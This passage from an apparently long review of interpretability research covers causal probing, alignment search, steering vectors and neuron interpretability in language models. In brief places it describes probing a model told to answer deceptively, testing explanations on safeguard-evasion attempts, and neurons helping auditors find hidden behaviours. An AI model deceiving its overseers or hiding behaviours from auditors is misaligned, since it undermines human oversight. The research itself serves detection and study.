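| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

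With iterative projection, random directions did more damage than the chosen ones in two of the three tests. The newer methods passed this control every time. Their results support the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but suggest that it depends on them much less. For example, erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

A second control puts the erased labels back and retrains the output layer. If the erasure removed only the labels, accuracy should recover. After the newer methods, it recovered to about 97 per cent, above the original 94 per cent. But the retraining and the labels can raise accuracy by themselves. Elazar and colleagues found that adding the labels without erasing anything raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so this control is fairly easy to pass.

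### Learning which direction to swap

Researchers can also search for the direction along which swapping values has the predicted effect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, then searches for the part of the representation that holds each step's result.

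Their smallest example is a network that outputs "true" if two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds these, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the inputs (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for (1, 1). We can try to change the first input from 0 to 1 by replacing the first hidden value, −0.34, with 0.60. The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation, replace the first value and redo the rotation, the hidden values become (0.60, 1.28) and the network outputs "true". The network therefore stores the first input separately from the second, along a direction that combines both neurons.

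In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation R, so the search learns it. The new vector is

R⁻¹[(I − D)R**h** + DR**h**′],

where D selects the rotated coordinates to copy from the second input. With one selected coordinate, this is the swap formula from the start of this section. The network's own weights stay fixed. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm works out the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap, then adjusts R by gradient descent to make that answer more likely. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

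Geiger and colleagues tested this on a network with 16 hidden units per layer that took four objects and indicated whether the first two and the last two were either both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. They hypothesised that the network compares the objects within each pair separately, then compares the two results. The best learned rotation scored 100 per cent, compared with at most 73 per cent for swapping groups of ordinary neurons and 50 per cent for guessing.

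A subspace can pass every swapping test and still be mislabelled. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, a search found a subspace that seemed to record whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". Swapping the subspace's values between inputs changed the output as predicted every time. But a further search split it into two parts, one for each word's identity, that worked almost as well (up to 98 per cent). The subspace apparently stored the two words, which the model compared later.

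The search can also succeed just because it has many candidates to choose from. It found nothing in small untrained networks, but its score rose when the hidden layer was very large. The search should therefore score higher on a trained network than on an untrained one of the same size, and the score should be computed on pairs of inputs that the search hasn't seen.

### Why an accurate probe can have no effect

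Emneby and colleagues found that a direction in Llama-2-7B could predict birth years without affecting the model's answers. They explained how this happens by comparing three ways of finding a direction: a linear probe without a penalty on its weights, a ridge probe with one, and alignment search.

The first test used a process simple enough that the correct output after every change is known. The process has three hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, then emits one of three symbols. The symbol matches the state 85 per cent of the time. An ideal predictor keeps track of a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. If it starts with no information and the first symbol is A, its belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and it should predict another A with probability 0.67.

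In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this process and showed that linear probes could read its belief state almost perfectly. They didn't test whether the network used the directions the probes found. Emneby and colleagues tested this by moving the network's activations towards a different belief and comparing its predictions with those implied by that belief. The three probabilities in the belief state add up to one, so each method finds a plane here instead of a single direction.

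In the second test, Llama-2-7B completed prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. The researchers replaced one person's position along a direction with another person's, at layer 8 on the last token of the name, and checked whether the model's expected decade moved to the other person's. Heinzerling and Inui had already found directions in language models that change answers about such attributes, so a failure here would suggest that the probe had picked the wrong direction.

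| Test | Method | Error in reading the attribute | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief state | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Belief state | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Belief state | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth year | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
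| Birth year | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Birth year | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both tests, the probe without a penalty was the best at reading the attribute and the worst at changing it. The birth-year errors after intervention are in squared decades. Without any intervention, the error is 13.7, which means being off by about 3.7 decades. The other two methods reduced this to about 2.7 and 2.5 decades, so even the best single direction gives only partial control.

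The cause is how a probe distributes its weights. If we use the principal components of the activations as axes, the weight on each axis is

*w* = cov / (variance + λ/*n*),

where cov is the covariance between that coordinate and the attribute, λ is the strength of the penalty and *n* is the number of examples. Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the attribute has a variance of 1. One axis holds only noise and has a standard deviation of 0.01. Another tracks the attribute, with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5.

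| | Noise axis | Real axis |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the attribute | about 0.00011, by chance | 5 |
| Variance | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.049 |

Without a penalty, the probe points almost exactly along the noise axis. It still predicts well, because a typical input adds about 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the prediction through the real axis and only 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011 through the noise axis. But a swap moves the activation along the probe's direction. If two inputs differ by 20 along the real axis, swapping along the unpenalised direction changes that coordinate by only about 0.04, compared with nearly 20 for the ridge direction.

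In Llama-2-7B, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, as one would expect if most of the covariance were noise. The unpenalised probe put most of its weight on components that hardly affected the output. Such components might still have had an effect in combination, so the researchers ran alignment search on the 100 with the most weight, but they found no direction that changed the answer.

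Testing the probe on new examples doesn't always reveal the problem. For birth years, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out people, which would have been a warning. For belief states, the unpenalised probe still decoded held-out sequences about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, yet changing its directions had no effect. Chance covariance can't fully explain that case, because the main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. One axis held 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight, but its variance was about 10⁻¹⁸, which may just be rounding error.

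In Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction has little weight on the largest component, which has a variance of 25,570 but little to do with birth year, so a penalty doesn't simply favour the axes with the most variance. Too strong a penalty also made the interventions worse. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by how well interventions work, not by how well the probe predicts. They chose and scored λ on the same data, which may make the ridge results look slightly better than they are, but they compared only about a dozen values, which limits this bias. The 26-degree angle between the ridge and alignment-search directions is better evidence that both methods found something the model uses, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle.

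### Splitting a truth probe into features

Even a useful probe direction may combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (AUC 0.98) into the features of a sparse autoencoder. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively.

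The researchers ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed features from the activation by subtracting each one's direction times its strength, and counted how often the answer changed.

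| | Features on both lists | Probe-only features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 13–27% | 6% | 1% |
| Average over five random seeds | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Held-out statements | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The higher figure in the first row comes from removing 54 features and the lower one from removing 16. The effect was smaller across the five seeds, and on held-out statements the shared features beat the probe-only ones by less than 4 points. The order is the same in every row, but the probe-only features are clearly of some use. Removing them also changed the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did.

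Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction does affect the model's answers. Removing a different set of 16 features, which the researchers chose by both activity and alignment with the probe, changed 17.6 per cent. The first ranking had ignored activity, and removing a rarely active feature does little, however well it matches the probe.

It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The model had answered "True" to 89 per cent of the statements, and the second ranking selected features by their effect on that word, so the features may encode a general tendency to answer "True". Swapping their values between true and false statements could test this. If the features represent truth, the answers should move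 in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement.

### Side effects

An intervention on one property can change the output by altering another. Moving a word along one semantic scale, for instance, also shifts the model's answers on overlapping scales. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on completeness (how fully the target property changes) and selectivity (how well other properties stay the same). Each score runs from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is the intervention's reliability. With a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5, the reliability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64. An intervention that changes nothing has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0.

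Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, scored higher on this measure than earlier methods by not using a probe. To turn a singular subject into a plural one, they change the activation in the direction that most increases the score for "are" minus the score for "is". They tested the method on Pythia-70M and Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Using the model's output vectors to choose the direction of the change avoids errors from a badly fitted probe, but it makes success less informative. At the last layer, adding the output vector for "are" and subtracting the one for "is" favours "are" after any text, even if the model has no representation of whether the subject is plural. A more demanding test is to change the activation at the subject, several layers earlier, and see whether the verb changes later in the sentence.

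### States the model never reaches

An intervention can also create an activation that no real input would produce, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even if every swapped value is ordinary. Suppose all natural activations lie within 1 of the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Emneby and colleagues used only values that real names produce, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

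Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produce such unnatural activations: moving activations by a difference of averages, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and alignment search. The results can still be right if the unnatural part doesn't affect the later layers, but it may trigger computations that never happen on real inputs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network in which this happens. It turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is *x*. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0. If we run the network on 1 but replace the component along the direction halfway between the first two axes with its value from a run on 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output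 becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for 5, but the swap produced it by using the difference in the first value to make the second value nonzero. The third value, through which the network normally passes the number, hasn't changed.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends as John hands someone a drink, the model scores "Mary" above "John" as the next word. Alignment search found a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to record the order of the names, and swapping it reduced the gap between the two scores by 47 per cent. But swapping the entire layer's activations slightly increased the gap. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the swap reduced the gap by only 14 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Swapping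 it reduced the gap by 141 per cent, which means "John" now scored higher on average, and removing the corresponding part lowered that figure only to 128 per cent.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the real examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the search. The first objection has some force for the small network because, as Makelov and colleagues themselves note, rotating its hidden axes makes the "illusory" direction take over the role of the normal one. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate parts of the model.

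Three checks are useful whatever these cases are called. Researchers can remove the part of a direction that the next weights ignore, swap the whole component for comparison, and measure how far the new activations lie from natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations to alignment search. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought the activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

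### Information that survives erasure

If erasing a property leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use the property, or the erasure may have been incomplete. Suppose large animals lie at 1 on some axis and small ones at −1, while large vehicles lie at −1 and small ones at 1. With equal numbers of each, large and small things both average 0. LEACE erases a property by making such averages equal, so it would change nothing here, even though an animal's position on the axis still reveals its size. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group that matters for the task. Only erasure within groups would remove size here.

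Scores can also rank most large things above small ones when the two averages are equal. If nine out of ten large things score 1, the tenth scores −9 and every small thing scores 0, both averages are 0, but a random large thing outranks a random small one 90 per cent of the time. Later layers aren't linear, so they could use either pattern. After erasing a property, researchers should therefore train new probes within each group, including nonlinear ones. If these probes can still predict the property, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

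Different interventions on the same direction can also seem to give conflicting results. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked language models about imaginary worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the correct answer at least 97 per cent of the time in all eight models, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53 per cent of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found the main direction in which activations differed between paired questions that swapped cause and effect.

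Erasing this direction removed 96 per cent of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions, while erasing a random one had almost no effect. But moving activations along this direction hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. Replacing the whole activation with one from a question that agreed with common sense corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers.

Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction to tell the two questions apart, but that the direction alone doesn't control the answer. The 96 per cent result behind the first conclusion is less surprising than it looks, because they had chosen the direction that captured the largest difference between such pairs and erased it at a late layer. That would probably make the predictions more alike whatever the direction represented. Replacing the whole activation copies everything about the other question,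 possibly including its answer. Neither result shows that the direction represents cause and effect.

### Steering that works on some inputs

An average effect can hide large differences between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines this in Llama 2-7B-Chat, with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each behaviour, the steering vector is the average difference between activations for answers that show the behaviour and for answers that don't. Earlier work had found that adding such vectors had the intended effect on average for many behaviours, but had no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others.

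Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual training questions pointed in similar directions. Suppose the difference is (1, 3) for half of the questions and (1, −3) for the other half. The average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with either, so adding it produces little of the change that any one question requires. Steering also worked better when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Both properties can be checked before steering and help predict reliability, but they don't guarantee it. The thesis suggests that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

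The study also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting steering vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. Since different directions can push the output the same way, successful steering doesn't identify one direction as the model's own dimension for a behaviour.

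## Whether single neurons have single meanings

Unlike directions found by steering, neuron axes are fixed by the architecture, because a transformer's feed-forward networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. But only experiments can show whether training has given each neuron a single meaning.

Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. By 2023 most researchers thought language models' neurons were mainly polysemantic. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are much easier to interpret than this view implied, though critics dispute how much the studies prove.

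Most recent language models use gated neurons, which Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) describe in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. The activation of such a neuron is

*a* = SiLU(**g**·**x**) × (**u**·**x**),

where **x** is the vector that the layer receives and **g** and **u** are weight vectors. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works like a gate. If **g**·**x** is 4, the activation is 11.8 when **u**·**x** is 3 and −11.8 when it is −3. If **g**·**x** is −4, the activation shrinks to about 0.2 in size in both cases. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector **w** to the residual stream. Its positive and negative activations, which researchers call its poles, therefore add opposite vectors, and recent studies interpret them separately.

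### From the sentiment neuron to learned dictionaries

In 2017 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose value tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Other neurons were harder to assign a single meaning. The best-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported one neuron that had large activations only on French text and another that had large activations on six unrelated phrases.

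In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Superposition offered an explanation, and many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. Some used transcoders, wide, sparse networks that learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input.

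### Testing a description by its predictions

Anyone who names a neuron after reading its top inputs can fall for hindsight, just as with film factors. The usual remedy is to treat the name as a prediction:

1. Collect passages on which the neuron fires strongly, and have a language model write a description of what they share.
2. Give the description to a second model, the judge, along with new passages.
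3. Have the judge predict where the neuron fires, or how strongly.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In the most detailed version, called simulation, the judge predicts the activation on every token. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2 and the judge predicts 0, 1, 9 and 0, the correlation is 0.95. One score on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, uses an easier task. The judge sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the description fits them. The true examples range from weak to strong activations, and the false ones have random tokens highlighted.

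A simulator can also help to choose a neuron's description. Choi and colleagues (2024) generated 20 descriptions for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one from which a specially trained simulator best predicted the neuron's activations, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Picking the best of 20 favours descriptions that scored well by chance, so the chosen one needs to be tested on passages that weren't used to choose it.

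A description can score well without capturing anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that in many settings such scores did not distinguish autoencoders trained on a real language model from those trained on a transformer with random weights. The study tested autoencoder features, but descriptions of neurons are scored the same way.

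### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested neurons without relying on descriptions, by looking for circuits, small sets of components that are enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. In their main task, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do". They measured the model's preference *m*, the score for the correct verb form minus the score for the wrong one.

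To rank the neurons, they compared sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They multiplied the change in each neuron's activation by an estimate of how much one unit of that activation affects *m*. For example, a neuron whose activation changes by 2 and whose effect is 0.3 per unit scores 0.6. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and calculated

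faithfulness = (*m* with the circuit − *m* with no circuit) / (*m* with the full model − *m* with no circuit).

If the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit alone scores it 3.8 points above, and a model with every neuron fixed at its average scores the two equally, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit's neurons at their averages to see whether the gap disappeared.

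About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features had to be about as large. But the circuits Arora and colleagues built from the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs needed about 100 times as many components as those built from neurons. These outputs go straight into the residual stream, where nothing fixes the axes, so the difference is good evidence that the neurons' axes are special. It also fits the earlier finding that BERT's coordinates were no easier to name than random directions, because those were coordinates of a layer's final output, not neurons.

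A neuron in a small circuit can still have several meanings. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of the 257 neurons they found to be important, they picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The groups have clear roles here, but several of their neurons have meanings that don't match the group's name. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

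The clearest single neuron was one that Choi and colleagues' method had described as firing on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions by rescaling only this neuron's activation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that match single neurons in 13 published transcoders. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if both its input and output directions closely matched those of one neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58 per cent of feature activations in the smallest model and 83 per cent in the largest. They also retrained transcoders from different seeds. A transcoder with about a million features shared only 22,000 of them with a second run, and nearly half of those were neuron features.

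These figures suggest that much of what transcoders reliably find was already in the neurons. But both runs imitated the same layer and so had the same neurons to find, which means the recurrence doesn't show that those neurons have single meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a case where the transcoder was clearer than the neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer and had no dedicated "red" neuron there. Some transcoder features, which each combined two to four neurons, responded only to red.

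Neurons might be readable even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream, where saving space matters more, but not among MLP neurons. One reason is that overlap everywhere would create too much interference.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since 2023, when the figure was 1.7 per cent, so the rise to about 90 per cent doesn't measure progress.

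The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one meaning. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. If so, the neuron has only one meaning. But people can find something in common between almost any two things, so the new label should be tested like any other. If it is correct, the neuron should respond to V shapes that aren't part of cats or cars, and respond less to cat faces when the V is hidden.

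Cammarata also describes how a neuron can acquire apparently unrelated inputs in small steps, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching a neuron develop during training is better evidence for such a history than inventing a link afterwards. The history explains why the inputs share a neuron, but it doesn't make them one concept. Someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" wouldn't predict that it fires on "do it yourself".

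Weak activations complicate the count further. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata therefore treats the 90 per cent as a rough guide, and notes that it also depends on choices such as whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern when they tested how easily one can tell a feature's inputs from those of other features. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse across the full range.

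The essay's evidence about the cause of polysemanticity comes from image models. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. The model's size and the amount of training data were the same, so a shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original's last layer was confusing. Chris Potts of Stanford University nevertheless considers the essay little more than a hunch.

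### How many activations matter

If weak activations hardly affect the output, describing the strong ones covers most of what a neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few small feed-forward networks, called experts, out of a large pool.

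When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token, the model's loss (the average cross-entropy per token) rose by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6 per cent. Most weak activations therefore have little effect on average, although they could still have large effects on a few unusual tokens.

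This result covers one model and leaves out the shared expert that processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted that expert too and found that the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 per cent. The study also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent.

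| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5 per cent in the largest Gemma 3 model, against 37.9 per cent in the smallest), but many more neurons in total. The rule may slightly exaggerate this increase because larger models usually start with a lower loss, which makes a 2.9 per cent rise smaller in absolute terms.

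These numbers are far larger than Arora and colleagues' 200, mainly because the two tests measure different things. A circuit for verb agreement has to preserve only the model's preference between two verb forms, and the neurons outside it keep their average activations. The loss depends on everything the model predicts, and the test based on it sets the other activations to zero. A person might therefore be able to read the neurons behind one choice, but not all the neurons behind a whole prediction.

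### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to study individual neurons and write descriptions. They sorted each neuron's important activations into "modes", according to which other neurons drive it and what its output does later. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Three of their tests of the descriptions were as follows:

- **Detection.** A judge with the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
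- **Simulation.** Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. Putting back the activations that a judge had predicted from the description repaired 73 per cent of the damage that was possible to repair, in the range where the neuron fires strongly.
- **Writing new inputs.** From the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

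The first test is easy because it compares the neuron's passages with random text. Suppose a neuron fires only on mentions of Colorado, but its description is "the American West". A judge using that description might accept all 50 passages about Colorado and wrongly accept only one of 50 random passages, scoring 99 per cent. If the other 50 passages were about Utah and Wyoming instead, the judge would accept them all, and the score would fall to 50 per cent. The 95 per cent result shows that the descriptions are roughly right, but not that they are precise.

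Shabalin and Piotrowski's results show that a neuron can be an excellent detector of a phrase in a particular test even though it responds most strongly to something else. For 1,500 two-word phrases, they used probes to find neurons that distinguish text containing the phrase from other text. The average AUC was 0.988, but the passage that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the strongest-activating passage contained the phrase 75.6 per cent of the time.

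In the simulation test, the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Writing new inputs to activate the neuron is a weaker test of whether it has only one meaning. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, someone who knows only about the cats could still write text that activates it strongly.

The choice of text matters too, as it did for BERT, whose coordinates seemed to have different themes in different collections. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing the Goodfire methods on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on system prompts and on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, because people most need explanations when a model behaves unexpectedly. The post also proposes a baseline, that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading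 the prompt.

### What a neuron adds, and the Jacobian lens

A neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still have one consistent effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers only the inputs that make it fire, and doesn't mention "John".

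Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to find out which words a neuron promotes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced this method in July 2026. The older logit lens multiplies a vector from a middle layer directly by the model's final matrix, which converts vectors into token scores. This works only if the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. The Jacobian lens translates the vector into the last layer's coordinates before multiplying it by the final matrix.

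The translation uses a Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of the final vector changes when one makes a small change to each coordinate of the earlier vector. The table differs from one context to another, so the lens averages it:

J = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(layer, *t*).

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position *t* in each prompt, and every position *t*′ from *t* onward. If U is the final matrix, the neuron's effect on the tokens' scores is roughly UJ**w** for a positive activation and −UJ**w** for a negative one.

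Suppose a neuron adds **w** = (1, 0), and the later layers on average turn this vector into (0, 1). If the final matrix has the rows (2, 0) for "tax" and (0, 2) for "John", the logit lens scores "tax" 2 and "John" 0. The Jacobian lens scores "tax" 0 and "John" 2, which are the neuron's actual average effects on the output.

With this lens, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

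This result is narrower than showing that 99 per cent of neurons have one meaning. The "John" neuron counts as contributing one concept, although a hacking tool and a Gospel writer have little in common except the name. "John" is a good label for predicting the neuron's effect, but it isn't enough to predict when the neuron fires.

In its basic form, the lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so a second contribution without a single-token name could go unnoticed. Averaging can also hide effects. If a vector raises the score for "John" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the lens's results are mostly unreadable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to positions with very erratic Jacobians. Their improved version groups similar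 activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor results.

### From readable neurons to complex behaviour

Even if every neuron had a clear label, explaining a model's behaviour would require knowing how thousands of them combine. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps recalling a fact correctly until researchers alter many of its neurons. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so researchers can interpret the parts of the mechanism, but usually no single neuron represents the fact itself. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

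Some computations involve relatively few neurons. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Unlike addition, though, most behaviour has no known correct procedure to compare the neurons with.

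Neurons can be useful even when they haven't been fully explained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

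Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but Hilton's objection can hold even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, because labelling neurons doesn't explain how they work together. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely in terms of their components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

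## Reading meaning from the weights

The same BERT coordinate seemed to represent song titles in one collection of texts and dated events in another. Reading a network's weights directly avoids this dependence on the choice of texts, because training fixes the weights before anyone chooses an input. But the weights don't show which inputs the network will receive, so a researcher who studies only the weights may find an easily interpreted direction that the model hardly ever uses.

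Researchers use the term "weight space" in two senses. The first refers to the matrices of a single network, which researchers often examine without running the network. In the second, each trained network is a point whose coordinates are all its weights, and researchers look for directions from one network to another. These directions order models instead of inputs. For example, one direction might order image generators by the age of the face each one draws.

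### From a weight vector to a list of words

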